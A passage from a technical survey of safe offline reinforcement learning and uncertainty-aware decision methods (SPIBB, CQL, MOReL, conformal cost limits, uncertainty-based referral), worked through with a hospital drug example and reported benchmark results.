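minus the improvement estimated in the model. Here V is the largest possible total reward, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The bound is very loose. Their main test problem has 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and a maximum reward of 1. With N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 181, although no policy can lose more than 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 33 million records for each pair. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds therefore comes from experiments.

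That test problem is a five-by-five grid where a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The past policy scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues ran the experiment 100,000 times, generating a new dataset and training policies on it each time, then averaged the scores of the worst 1% of runs. Plain learning beat the past policy on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because it relied on state-action pairs that appeared only once or twice. The looser variant of SPIBB outscored the past policy even in its worst runs.

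Two pessimistic methods in the same comparison were harder to control. One planned for the worst environment consistent with the data. It kept to the middle of the grid, where records were densest, and ignored the goal. The other subtracted a penalty for rarely tried actions. It did very well on average with a penalty weight of 0.003, but ignored the goal at 0.004 and behaved like plain learning at 0.002.

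SPIBB helps less when the past policy is poor. On random problems with 50 states and such a policy, it was too cautious with small datasets, and plain learning did better. When the past policy was close to optimal, only SPIBB was safe in its worst runs. Laroche and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on a simulated helicopter, counting similar states as partial records. Ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than the past policy on average. SPIBB improved the average with any threshold of at least 1, and improved the worst 10% of runs once the threshold reached 8.

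### CQL: lowering the values of untried actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put no restriction on the policy and changed the value estimates instead. Their method, CQL, chooses Q to minimise

α · E[log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q̄(s)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²].

The sum is over all actions, Q̄(s) is the average value of the actions the past policy took in s, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The squared term is the usual Q-learning error. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it mainly lowers the values of the actions currently rated highest. Because Q̄(s) is subtracted, minimising the penalty also raises the values of the recorded actions.

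In the ward example, the drug starts at 0.9 and no drug at 0.4. The penalty lowers each action's value at a rate proportional to the action's share of the sum of exponentials minus its probability under the past policy. The drug has a share of 0.62 and a past probability of 0, so its value falls. No drug has a share of 0.38 and a past probability of 1, so its value rises by the same amount. If α times the step size is 0.5, one step takes the drug to 0.59 and no drug to 0.71, which reverses their order. The squared term then pulls the value for no drug back towards the recorded 0.4. Nothing in the records stops the drug's value from falling, so the target for admission eventually approaches 0.36.

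Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. CQL's gains were largest on datasets that mixed random and expert behaviour. On one of these, for a walking robot, CQL scored 91.1 and the best earlier method scored 2.7. On the hardest maze tasks, CQL scored about 15 and every other method scored zero. On purely random Hopper data, it scored 10.8, slightly below the best alternative's 12.0.

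They also compared the predicted values with the rewards the policies actually earned. On one Hopper dataset, CQL's prediction was 7.5 too low, while a simpler version without the Q̄(s) term was 157 too low. A common precaution is to train several value networks and use the lowest estimate. With 20 networks, the lowest estimate was still 885,000 too high.

### MOReL: a halting state in the learned model

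*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) first learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Planning in such a model is risky because the planner can exploit the model's errors. MOReL therefore adds a detector that labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. It then modifies the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the policy stays forever and receives a penalty of κ at every step. An ordinary planning algorithm then finds the best policy in the modified model.

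With κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, HALT has a value of −κ/(1 − γ) = −10. If the detector marks the drug as unknown, giving it on the ward is worth about −9, apart from any immediate reward. The planner chooses no drug on the ward and sends patients home at the first visit. The penalty also makes the planner avoid earlier actions that are likely to lead to an unknown pair.

In theory, a state-action pair is known if the learned model is guaranteed to be within a stated distance of the truth. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and marked a pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differed by more than a threshold. The policy may therefore use an untried action if the four networks agree about its result, which is useful when they generalise correctly but dangerous when they share the same mistake.

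MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. On twelve D4RL tasks it averaged 64.4, compared with 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO, which is also model-based. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that MOReL ends a simulated sequence when it reaches an unknown state-action pair, while MOPO subtracts a penalty and lets the sequence continue. Small gaps in these tables deserve some caution. Kidambi and colleagues took CQL's scores from the CQL paper, but they list 86.6 for one Hopper dataset, while a table by Kumar and colleagues lists 58.0, perhaps because the two scores come from different versions.

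Without the halting state, planning in the learned model also produced some good policies, but on three of the four robots performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. The halting state could not make up for poor data. For a four-legged robot, MOReL scored 3,663 with records from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with records from a random one.

### What the trained policies do in use

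These methods all discourage untried actions during training, but they differ in what happens once the policy is in use.

| Method | Familiar state with some untried actions | State unlike any in the data |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Takes the best of several actions that resemble recorded ones | Takes the best of whatever actions the imitating network generates |
| SPIBB | Keeps the past probability of rarely recorded actions and gives the rest to the best well-recorded one | Copies the past policy completely |
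| CQL | Usually takes a recorded action, because training lowered the values of the others | Takes an action based on extrapolated values |
| MOReL | Avoids an untried action unless the networks agreed about its result | Takes whatever action the trained policy outputs |

In an unfamiliar state, such as a patient from group C, the simple version of BCQ has no recorded actions to choose from, so its rule is undefined. The problem is harder to see in the neural-network version, because a generative network produces candidate actions for any input. CQL applies its penalty only in recorded states. Kumar and colleagues note that training never uses values at unrecorded states, but that the policy may still encounter such states once deployed.

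SPIBB comes closest to handing decisions to a fallback. Laroche and colleagues describe it as asking the past policy for help when it does not know whether it knows, an idea they credit to the KWIK learners of Li and colleagues. If every action in a state has fewer than N records, the result is the same as returning control to the past policy.

However, SPIBB can do this only if someone can compute the past policy's probabilities in the new state. This is possible if the past policy was a program, but if it was doctors' habits, the analyst can only estimate the probabilities from the records, which contain nothing about group C. SPIBB also doesn't signal when it falls back on the past policy, so no doctor learns that a case was unusual. Because it copies the old probabilities, it also repeats old mistakes. If doctors gave a harmful drug to 5% of patients and there are too few records of its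 use, the strict version will keep giving it to 5% of patients.

MOReL's halt looks more like abstention, but it exists only in the model used for training. The trained policy has no HALT action, and Kidambi and colleagues evaluate it without the detector, so a real robot in an unfamiliar state receives another motor command. Training gives the policy little guidance in such a state, because every action there leads to HALT and the actions differ only in their immediate rewards. An engineer could run the detector alongside the policy and stop the robot when the networks disagree, but the penalty κ doesn't account for the real consequences of stopping, such as a hopping robot falling over when it stops in mid-air.

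### Limiting departures and deferring openly

The count in SPIBB applies to each pair separately, so a policy can still depart from past practice at every step of a long sequence. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (2023) limits the total number of departures and chooses where to make them using dynamic programming, which works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. Suppose a policy may depart from past practice only once in three visits, and the estimated gains from doing so are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05. It should depart at the second visit and follow past practice at the other two.

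The limit also restricts how often the calculation can take a maximum over uncertain estimates, so errors have fewer chances to build up. But limiting only the number of departures does not stop the policy from using its one departure on an untried drug with an inflated value. The limit resembles Sachdeva and colleagues' cap on the share of choices going to untried actions, except that it counts every departure from the past policy. The 2023 paper reports strong benchmark results and leaves open how a smaller budget affects the theoretical guarantees.

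*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that keeps, in each state, only the actions that have at least N records and an average recorded return no lower than the state's overall average. If no action qualifies, the method explicitly hands over the decision by outputting DEFER. It plans over the remaining states, called decision points, and treats the past policy's actions between them as one long step. Training does not require the past policy's probabilities, but evaluating the result requires some access to that policy, for example through a silent trial.

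In group A, 66 of the 100 patients recovered, so the overall average is 0.66. With N = 40, the method recommends the drug because 40 patients received it and 75% of them recovered. With N = 50, the method defers because the drug has too few records and the average for untreated patients is too low. It also defers on every patient in group C. In group B, every record is of an untreated patient, so the average for untreated patients equals the overall average. The rule accepts ties, so the method recommends leaving patients untreated, and the doctor gets no warning that the drug is untested in this group.

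Sharma and colleagues designed two small problems to expose weaknesses in the earlier methods. In one, a good action leads to many different states, each of them rare in the data. A pessimistic method penalises these states and so rejects the action, even though the data include enough records of the action to show that it works. In the other, one of ten actions is best, one is mediocre and eight are very bad, and the past policy usually takes the mediocre one. CQL picks the mediocre action if its penalty is strong and may pick a bad one if the penalty is weak. On a grid problem, SPIBB's worst runs got worse when it had to estimate the past policy from the data.

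Their guarantee is tighter than SPIBB's because it depends on the number of pairs with at least N records, not on the number of possible pairs. For the five-by-five grid with N = 10 and δ = 0.05, it limits the loss to about 17 even if all 100 pairs qualify, compared with 181 for SPIBB, but 17 is still far more than any policy could lose. The method also deferred on over 95% of decisions in a set of intensive-care records.

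Other researchers have continued to improve methods that always act. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines a conservative penalty with targets that use several recorded steps. The parameter λ sets how much weight the target gives to the rewards that actually followed. In the admission example, ignoring the penalty, the one-step target is 0.81 and the recorded sequence gives 0.36. With λ = 0.9 the target is 0.405, which is low enough for the policy to send patients home. A drawback is that the estimates stay closer to the value of the past policy. Kim and Oh claim that their method does at least as well as that policy and reduces excessive pessimism, and report consistent gains over one-step methods on D4RL.

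MOReL's construction also remains in use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the canonical method of its type, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its rule for cutting off simulated sequences is equivalent to adding a MOReL-style halting state. The 2026 version gives this state a reward of zero, whereas MOReL gives it a penalty. As with inverse propensity weighting, if a recovery scored 0 and a failure −1, zero would be the best possible value, and the planner would favor the actions with the least data.

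## Cost limits that become uninformative where data is missing, 2019 to 2023

SPIBB, CQL and the other offline methods change which action a policy takes, but they don't give a doctor a figure for how badly a particular decision might turn out. Statisticians can provide one by calculating an upper limit on the decision's cost that holds with a stated probability. If the records contain too little about the decision, the limit rises to the worst possible cost, as the upper end of Manski's bounds did for the drug in group B. A policy could abstain when the limit is uninformative in this way.

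### Limits from ranks

Most work on such limits uses conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. Suppose a hospital has recorded how many days 19 similar patients stayed, and a 20th patient arrives. The method assumes only that the order of the patients carries no information, a condition called exchangeability. The new patient then has a 1 in 20 chance of having the longest stay. The longest recorded stay is therefore an upper limit on the new patient's stay that holds with 95% probability, whatever the distribution of stays.

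With only 18 records, there is a 1 in 19 chance, or 5.3%, that the new patient's stay is longer than all of them. A 95% limit allows only a 5% chance of failure, so even the longest recorded stay is too low, and the method returns infinity, or the worst possible cost if there is one. In general, if the limit may fail with probability α and there are n records, the limit is the k-th smallest recorded cost, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. When k is larger than n, no recorded cost is high enough. This happens with fewer than 19 records at 95% and with fewer than 4 at 80%.

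Ranking raw costs ignores what the hospital knows about each patient. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the usual refinement, which fits a predictive model to half the records and ranks its errors on the other half. Suppose the second half has 99 records, α is 0.1 and the 90th smallest error is 6 days. If the model predicts a stay of 12 days for a new patient, the interval runs from 6 to 18 days. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model's large errors make the intervals wide.

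### Weighting the ranks

Exchangeability fails if the new patients are older than the recorded ones, or differ from them in some other way. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to cases where the mix of contexts changes but the relation between context and outcome stays the same. Each record gets a weight w(x), the frequency of its context among new cases divided by its frequency in the records. The normalised weight of the new case is

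p_new = w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

and each record's normalised weight has the same denominator. The method sorts the errors and adds up the weights of the records until the total reaches 1 − α. The new case's own share counts as an infinite error, so if p_new is larger than α, the records never reach the required total and the interval is infinite.

With α = 0.1 and 99 records whose weights add up to 99, a new patient with a weight of 5 has a share of 4.8% and gets a finite interval, while a patient with a weight of 12 has a share of 10.8% and gets an infinite interval. If all weights are equal, the share is 1/(n + 1), which exceeds 5% when there are fewer than 19 records, the same number as before.

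Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear model to a quarter of the data, ranked its errors on another quarter and kept the rest for testing. To create a shift, they resampled the test cases to favour low frequencies and high values of one thickness measure. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift but only 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

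Those were the true weights, which the experimenters knew because they had created the shift. They also estimated weights by training a classifier to tell recorded contexts from new ones, which gave 91.0% coverage. One of their classifiers, a random forest, gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases. That implies an infinite weight, so they capped its probabilities at 0.99.

Uneven weights also reduce the amount of usable data. A common approximation for the effective number of records is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 10 of 100 records have a weight of 9.1 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.1, the effective number is about 12.

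The guarantee requires that every context among the new cases could also have appeared in the records. For a patient from group C, computing the weight would mean dividing by zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

### A limit for every action

Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2020), in *Learning Robust Decision Policies from Observational Data*, used weighted limits to choose actions. They treat a change of policy as a shift. If the new policy always gave the drug, a recorded patient who took it with propensity e would need a weight of 1/e, as in inverse propensity weighting. Records of the other action get a weight of zero. The procedure for a new patient has four steps:

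1. Estimate the propensity of each action in each context. Osama and colleagues do this by modelling the contexts of the people who received each action, although an existing propensity model also works.
2. Pick one action, weight the records of that action by one over their propensities, and give the new patient a weight in the same way.
3. Try each possible cost y for the new patient. Compute the weighted average cost with y included, then keep y if its distance from that average is no larger than the 1 − α point of the weighted distances. The highest cost that remains is the limit.
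4. Repeat this for the other actions, choose the action with the lowest limit and report that limit with the decision.

The aim is to reduce bad outcomes, even if the average gets slightly worse. In the main simulation, a policy decides whether to treat each of 200 patients for high blood pressure, and the cost is the change in pressure. With treatment, the average change is the patient's age minus 45, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Without treatment, the average change is one unit lower, but the standard deviation is 20. A policy that minimises the average cost therefore treats nobody. With α at 20%, the policy of Osama and colleagues treats men from 41 to 54 and women of all ages in the data. Its average cost is higher, but large increases in blood pressure are less common.

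Few younger men in the simulation receive treatment, so the limit on the cost of treating them rises to the maximum and the policy leaves them untreated.

### How rare an action must be

The paper shows that the limit rises to the maximum as an action becomes rare but does not say how rare it has to be. The threshold follows from the weights. If the new patient's normalised weight exceeds α, the records together hold less than 1 − α, so even the worst possible cost passes the test in step 3. A recorded patient has probability e of taking the action and a weight of 1/e if she does, so she adds 1 to the total on average. With n records and some overlap everywhere, the total is therefore about n, and the normalised weight of a new patient with propensity e is about

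(1/e) / (n + 1/e) = 1 / (1 + ne).

This exceeds α when

e < (1 − α) / (αn).

For α = 0.2 and n = 200, the threshold is 2%. At that propensity, the hospital would expect four of 200 such patients to have taken the action, which is the number of records an 80% limit needs without weights. With 10,000 records, the threshold falls to 0.04%.

The blood-pressure simulation offers a check, although its printed propensity formula appears to have a sign error. As printed, it makes treatment most common among young men, whereas the text and the figure have the propensity approach zero for them. With the sign reversed, the propensity for men is

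0.20 / (1 + exp(−(age − 45)/2)),

which reaches 2% at an age of 40.6. This agrees with the 41 years at which the policy of Osama and colleagues begins to treat men.

Osama and colleagues report an uninformative limit for leaving older women untreated. The threshold does not explain this result, because these women's probability of going untreated is at least 5% under either sign, and true weights would keep the limit informative in a typical sample. Osama and colleagues instead estimated the weights with a model they describe as misspecified, which may account for the difference.

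A limit can also reach the worst value when data is plentiful. In group A, 25% of patients who took the drug failed to recover. If failure has a cost of 1 and recovery a cost of 0, more than 20% of these patients have a cost of 1, so the 80% limit for the drug is 1 however many of them the hospital records. A limit of 1 can therefore result from missing data or from frequent bad outcomes, and the new patient's normalised weight distinguishes the two.

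### When every limit is uninformative

Osama and colleagues write that uninformative limits indicate the data cannot support a reliable decision. But the policy picks the action with the lowest limit, so a single uninformative limit only removes one action from consideration. In group B, the limit for the drug is the worst possible cost. If the limit for no treatment is lower, the policy leaves the patient untreated without warning the doctor.

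The policy signals indecision only if every action has an uninformative limit, and missing data will almost never cause this. The propensities in any context add up to 1, so with two actions, at least one has a propensity of 50% or more. Under the same approximation as before, both limits can exceed the threshold at α = 0.2 only if there are fewer than eight records. With ten actions, all ten limits can exceed it only if there are fewer than 40.

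This also applies to group C, where the hospital has no records at all. A fitted propensity model still returns two probabilities that add up to 1. If it gives 50% for each action, a patient from group C has a normalised weight of about 1% with 200 records, and both limits can look informative. The weight compares how common an action is with how common the context is, so it may not rise when the context has no records under any action. The paper warns that the policy may fail in a different population, but its limits do not show when this has happened.

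### An average over patients

Conformal limits hold on average over all patients, so they can fail much more often for some patients than for others. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, predicted the outcomes of a new policy for recommending websites. With a 90% target, their prediction sets contained the true relevance score 89.6% of the time. The rate was 95.0% for websites with the top score but only 52.6% for those with a score of 1. Calibrating separately for each score brought the rate to at least 92.8% for every score but made the sets larger.

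In Osama and colleagues' policy, the limit for an action depends on the patient's context only through the action's propensity. Two patients with the same propensity get the same limit, even if one is 25 and the other is 55. Suppose the hospital in the blood-pressure simulation treated everyone and had a very large sample. If the ages of each sex have a standard deviation of 5 years, the limit on the increase in pressure would be about 4 units. It would hold for about 90% of patients, more than the required 80%, because the method allows for errors in both directions. But treatment raises the pressure of a man over 50 by more than 5 units, so the limit would fail for nearly all such men and hold for nearly all women.

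Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that, without further assumptions, no useful limit can hold with the stated probability in every context. As Tibshirani and colleagues state the result, a method that gives this guarantee for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at any context whose probability is zero, such as an exact value of a continuous measurement.

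This is because such a context almost surely never appears in the records. If age is exact to the second, nobody in the data has the new patient's age. Costs could be very high in a tiny range around that age, and the records would almost certainly look the same as if costs were normal at every age. The interval has to allow for this possibility at every age. A trivial method achieves 95% coverage in every context by returning an infinite interval 95% of the time and an empty one otherwise.

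The theorem does not apply to groups that have positive probability, such as group A. The hospital can rank costs separately for each action within such a group, and the limit is infinite only if there are too few records. At 80%, group A has enough records of both options, group B has enough only for no treatment, and group C has no records of either. Both of group C's limits are therefore uninformative, a signal that propensity weights did not provide.

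For continuous features, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest giving large weights to records near a chosen point and small weights to the rest. In the simplest form, recorded patients aged within five years of the new patient get a weight of 1 and all others get 0. A 95% limit is then infinite if fewer than 19 recorded patients are in that range, so the method would also detect an unfamiliar age. However, someone has to choose the width of the range, and the guarantee covers patients drawn at random from that range, not patients of the exact age at its centre. The method also has to recalculate the weights for every new centre.

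### Choosing the lowest limit

The proof by Osama and colleagues covers each action separately, as if everyone received that action. The policy then picks the action with the lowest limit, which favours limits that are too low. Missing overlap can make this worse.

Suppose a hospital has many thousands of records and the longest possible stay is 90 days. For 85% of patients, doctors have often given the drug and often withheld it. These patients stay for 10 days without the drug. With it, 82% of them stay for 5 days and 18% for 20 days. The other 15% of patients never get the drug and stay for 30 days. With α = 0.2, steps 2 and 3 give a limit of about 10.4 days for the drug in the first group, 90 days for the drug in the second, and 16 days for no drug in either group.

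| Patients | Share | Policy's choice | Limit | Stays above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both options on record | 85% | Drug | 10.4 days | 18% |
| Drug never used | 15% | No drug | 16 days | 100% |

If everyone received the drug, 15.3% of stays would exceed their limits, and if nobody did, 15% would. Both are below the permitted 20%. Under the policy, about 30% of stays exceed their limits (0.85 × 18% + 15%). The limit is wrong for every patient in the second row because it comes mostly from patients who recover sooner.

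With two actions, the proportion of costs above the limit can't exceed 2α, which is 40% here. The simplest fix is to compute each limit with α/2, although with 200 records this raises the propensity threshold from 2% to 4.5%. In the blood-pressure simulation, the proportion was close to the target, so the problem isn't always large.

### Estimated weights and the infant-health test

Taufiq and colleagues prove that using estimated weights lowers the guaranteed coverage by at most half the average absolute error in the weights. True weights average 1 over the recorded data. If the estimates are off by 0.1 on average, a 90% guarantee becomes 85%. This bound is reassuring only if the error is small, and no one can measure the error without the true weights.

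In their experiment with a continuous action, comparable to a drug dose, the past policy chose doses around a typical value for each patient, and the new policies shifted that value upward by as much as 2.5 standard deviations. With estimated weights, coverage was close to the 90% target for moderate shifts but fell short when the old and new doses barely overlapped. With true weights, coverage did not fall below the target. The average interval widened from 4.7 to 8.1 units as the shift increased and relevant data became scarcer. An estimated weight that is too small suppresses this widening, and the estimates are least reliable where overlap is weak.

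Osama and colleagues also tested their policy on data from the Infant Health and Development Program, which studied home visits and special childcare for premature and low-birth-weight infants. They used the recorded features of 747 children but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the result of either action for each child. After reducing the 25 features to 4, they trained the policy on 600 children and tested it on the other 147. Over 500 runs, costs exceeded the limit 18.6% of the time, against a target of 20%.

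When outcomes were more variable with treatment than without it, a linear policy that minimised the average cost led to more very bad outcomes. Osama and colleagues' policy treated fewer children in this case. These results suggest that the limits can tolerate some error in the weights. But the programme had assigned treatment at random, with the same probability for every child, so the experiment did not test what happens without overlap.

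### Limit curves for a whole policy

One can fix a policy first and then bound the loss of the next person it serves, instead of giving each decision its own limit. This avoids the problem of choosing the lowest limit, provided that the policy is tested on records that were not used to choose it. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) plots such limits for every probability from 0 to 1 as a "limit curve". The method also allows for errors in the propensity model, including errors from factors that the records omit.

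The user chooses a number Γ (gamma) of at least 1, which says how far the true odds of an action may differ from the estimated odds. At Γ = 2, the true odds may be half or double the estimate. For a policy that treats everyone, a treated patient with an estimated propensity of ê then has a weight somewhere between

1 + (1/ê − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/ê − 1).

With ê = 0.2, the weight is 5 at Γ = 1 but could be anywhere from 3 to 9 at Γ = 2. To be cautious, the method gives low weights to records with losses below the proposed limit and high weights to those above it. It sets aside part of the data to find an upper bound on the next person's weight.

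Ek and colleagues define the informativeness of a curve as the highest probability at which its limit is still below the worst possible loss. Increasing Γ reduces informativeness because it lowers the total weight of the records below the limit and raises the possible weight of the next person. Suppose we compute the limit from 500 records, 100 of them from treated patients who each have an estimated propensity of 0.2. If we use the upper weight for the next treated patient and ignore the small probability that this bound fails, informativeness is about 99% at Γ = 1 and 95% at Γ = 3. If only 10 patients were treated and the propensity is 0.02, informativeness falls from about 91% at Γ = 1 to 54% at Γ = 3.

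A simulation by Ek and colleagues gave a similar result. They evaluated a policy of treating everyone, using 1,000 records from each of three past policies and a hidden factor that changed the odds up to twofold. Informativeness stayed around 90% even at Γ = 3 when no inverse propensity was above 8.4, but dropped to just above 60% when inverse propensities went up to 55.6. In a separate check of validity, the curves for Γ = 2 and Γ = 3 were valid, but the curve for Γ = 1 was invalid because it did not account for the hidden factor. The limits at Γ = 3 were much higher than necessary, and quadrupling the sample did not fix this.

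They also used survey data on 1,107 Americans to compare low and high seafood consumption, with blood mercury level as the loss. Among women, the expected level under high consumption was about 3.3 micrograms per litre, well below the guidance value of 8 for women of child-bearing age. But the method could certify only that about 80% of women would stay below 8 at Γ = 1, and about 50% at Γ = 3. For low consumption, the figure was about 95% for every Γ from 1 to 3. An analyst who looked only at averages might have considered both policies safe.

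A limit curve describes a population, so a doctor can't use it to decide which patients to refer. If its limits are too high, the hospital can reject the policy as a whole, much as it would if the policy failed a test using the method of Thomas and colleagues.

*Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data* (Ek and Zachariah, 2023) extends limit curves to a population that differs from the one in a trial. The method requires complete records from the trial but only the contexts of people in the new population. A model estimates the odds that a person with a given context belongs to the new population instead of the trial, and these odds become part of each trial record's weight. Here Γ limits the error in the estimated odds.

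They suggest choosing Γ by removing one known factor at a time and checking how much the estimated odds change. In a version of the mercury study with a simulated trial, removing age, income or education changed the odds by less than a factor of 2. They conclude that a Γ between 1.5 and 2 is credible if any unrecorded factor has less influence than these. With Γ up to 2, the method could certify a 90% probability that a person who eats little seafood has a mercury level below 8. In a separate simulation, informativeness was 95% at Γ = 1 and 90% at Γ = 2.

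If the trial covers only a small part of the new population, the weights are large and the limits become less informative, but Ek and Zachariah point out that the limits remain valid. Their validity depends on the error in the odds staying within Γ. If the trial could never have included anyone from group C, the true odds for that group are infinite, and no finite Γ covers the error unless the model also returns infinite odds. The method calculates weights only for people in the trial, so it calculates none for group C. Comparing the contexts in the two populations directly could reveal that these patients are missing from the trial.

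## Withholding a recommendation or keeping the existing rule, 2020 to 2023

The limits that Osama and colleagues compute depend on a patient's context only through the propensity, so they can miss a patient who resembles nobody in the records. Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, use the whole context. They train neural networks to estimate how much a treatment would help a given patient, and measure how much the estimate varies among networks that are plausible given the records. If it varies too much, the system makes no recommendation and refers the patient to a human expert.

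### Measuring uncertainty about an effect

In the simplest version, one network learns μ₁(x), the average outcome with treatment, from the treated patients. A second network learns μ₀(x), the average outcome without treatment, from the untreated ones. The estimated effect is μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), and the system recommends treatment if this is positive. Jesson and colleagues place a probability distribution over the weights of the two networks, ω₁ and ω₀, and define the epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the effect over this distribution:

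Var[μ₁(x; ω₁) − μ₀(x; ω₀)].

They leave out randomness in individual outcomes, which is a separate term. A patient whose outcome is close to a coin toss can therefore still get a recommendation if the records cover both options well.

Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large network, so Jesson and colleagues approximate it with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting. It is normally disabled after training, but they leave it on, run each patient's data through the networks 100 times and take the variance of the 100 estimated effects.

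The table shows how this might look for groups A and B of the hospital example, with four invented runs instead of 100. The entries are recovery rates in percent.

| Run | A: drug | A: no drug | A: effect | B: drug | B: no drug | B: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 64 | +2 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 2 | 84 | 57 | +27 | 60 | 21 | +39 |
| 3 | 72 | 61 | +11 | 30 | 19 | +11 |
| 4 | 78 | 58 | +20 | 80 | 20 | +60 |

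The average effect is +15 points in group A and +25 in group B, so a system using only averages would recommend the drug to both. The standard deviation is about 9 points in group A and 27 in group B. With a standard deviation threshold of 15, the system recommends the drug in group A and withholds advice in group B. In group C, the estimates without the drug should vary too, because neither network was trained on such patients.

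A threshold on variance ignores the sign of the effect. If every run for a group favoured the drug, with effects ranging from +30 to +90 points, the system would still withhold its recommendation.

### Nines and twos

Jesson and colleagues built a test from images of handwritten digits in which each image represents a patient. Treatment always harms odd digits and helps even ones.

| Digit | Training images | Treated | Propensity |
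|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6,000 | about 666 | 1/9 |
| 2 | about 666 | all | 1 |
| Each of the other eight | about 666 | about 333 | 1/2 |

A good system should reject twos first, because the data contain no untreated twos. It should reject nines last, because there are twice as many treated nines as treated threes, and far more untreated nines than untreated threes. A propensity threshold also rejects the twos first, but it rejects the nines next, because their propensity of 1/9 is further from one half than that of any remaining digit. Jesson and colleagues note that an analyst who followed standard trimming guidelines could reasonably keep estimated propensities between about 0.05 and 0.75, and would then start to discard nines. If the system has to reject half of all images, it could keep only the nines, whereas a propensity rule would use most of its rejections on nines.

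Jesson and colleagues report figures for one of their five neural models, with half the images rejected. The true effects are all +1 or −1. When the system rejected the most uncertain images, the root-mean-square error in the estimated effect was 0.04 and 0.0% of recommendations were wrong, compared with 0.23 and 0.5% for propensity trimming and 0.30 and 1.0% for random rejection. They warn that propensity trimming can be worse than random rejection, although it was better here. Twos make up 5.6% of the images, so a 1% error rate under random rejection means that the model's recommendations were correct for at least four-fifths of them, even though its training data contained no untreated twos.

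To show this model which evidence was missing, they also added to the training data a copy of each recorded image paired with the opposite treatment, along with a term that discourages confident conclusions about the copy. This made the uncertainty rise more sharply where overlap failed in a simple illustration, but it made almost no difference to the errors on the digits.

### Infant health and the ACIC data

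Osama and colleagues had used the infant-health data with treatment assigned at random. Jesson and colleagues used a version that leaves out the treated children of non-white mothers, so overlap fails for part of the sample. It has 139 treated and 608 untreated children, again with simulated outcomes. In a second test, they also removed the children of unmarried mothers, about half the total, from the training data but not from the test data. They hid marital status from the models, so the models could recognise the missing families only through other features. The third dataset, from a competition at the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC), has 4,802 cases and 58 features.

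The table gives the typical error in the estimated effect among the cases that still got a recommendation. BART, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, provides a measure of uncertainty without dropout.

| Data | Share withheld | Model | Random | Propensity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant health | 10% | Two networks | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| | | BART | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
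| Infant health, unmarried mothers missing | 50% | Two networks | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| | | BART | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| ACIC 2016 | 10% | Two networks | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| | | BART | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Withholding recommendations based on the model's uncertainty gave the lowest error for all six models on all three datasets. When unmarried mothers were missing from the training data, propensity scores hardly helped, because they compare treated with untreated families and do not show whether a family resembles any in the data.

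The experiments compare ways of choosing when to withhold a recommendation, but do not show how often to withhold one. Jesson and colleagues give a wrong recommendation a penalty of 1 and a referral no penalty, so a system that referred everyone would have a perfect score. To decide how many patients to refer, a hospital would also have to account for the expert's time and mistakes.

### Networks that agree without evidence

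The method works only if the runs give different predictions where records are missing, and dropout does not guarantee this. Suppose the networks receive an input that is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Every treated patient in the records belongs to group A, so this input is always 0 when the first network trains, and its weights have no effect on the fit. Jesson and colleagues combine dropout with a penalty on large weights, which can shrink these unused weights towards zero. If they reach zero, the input no longer affects the network's predictions, and every run gives group B the same prediction as group A. The system would then recommend the drug to group B, with an estimated benefit of 55 points and no more uncertainty about the drug than in group A.

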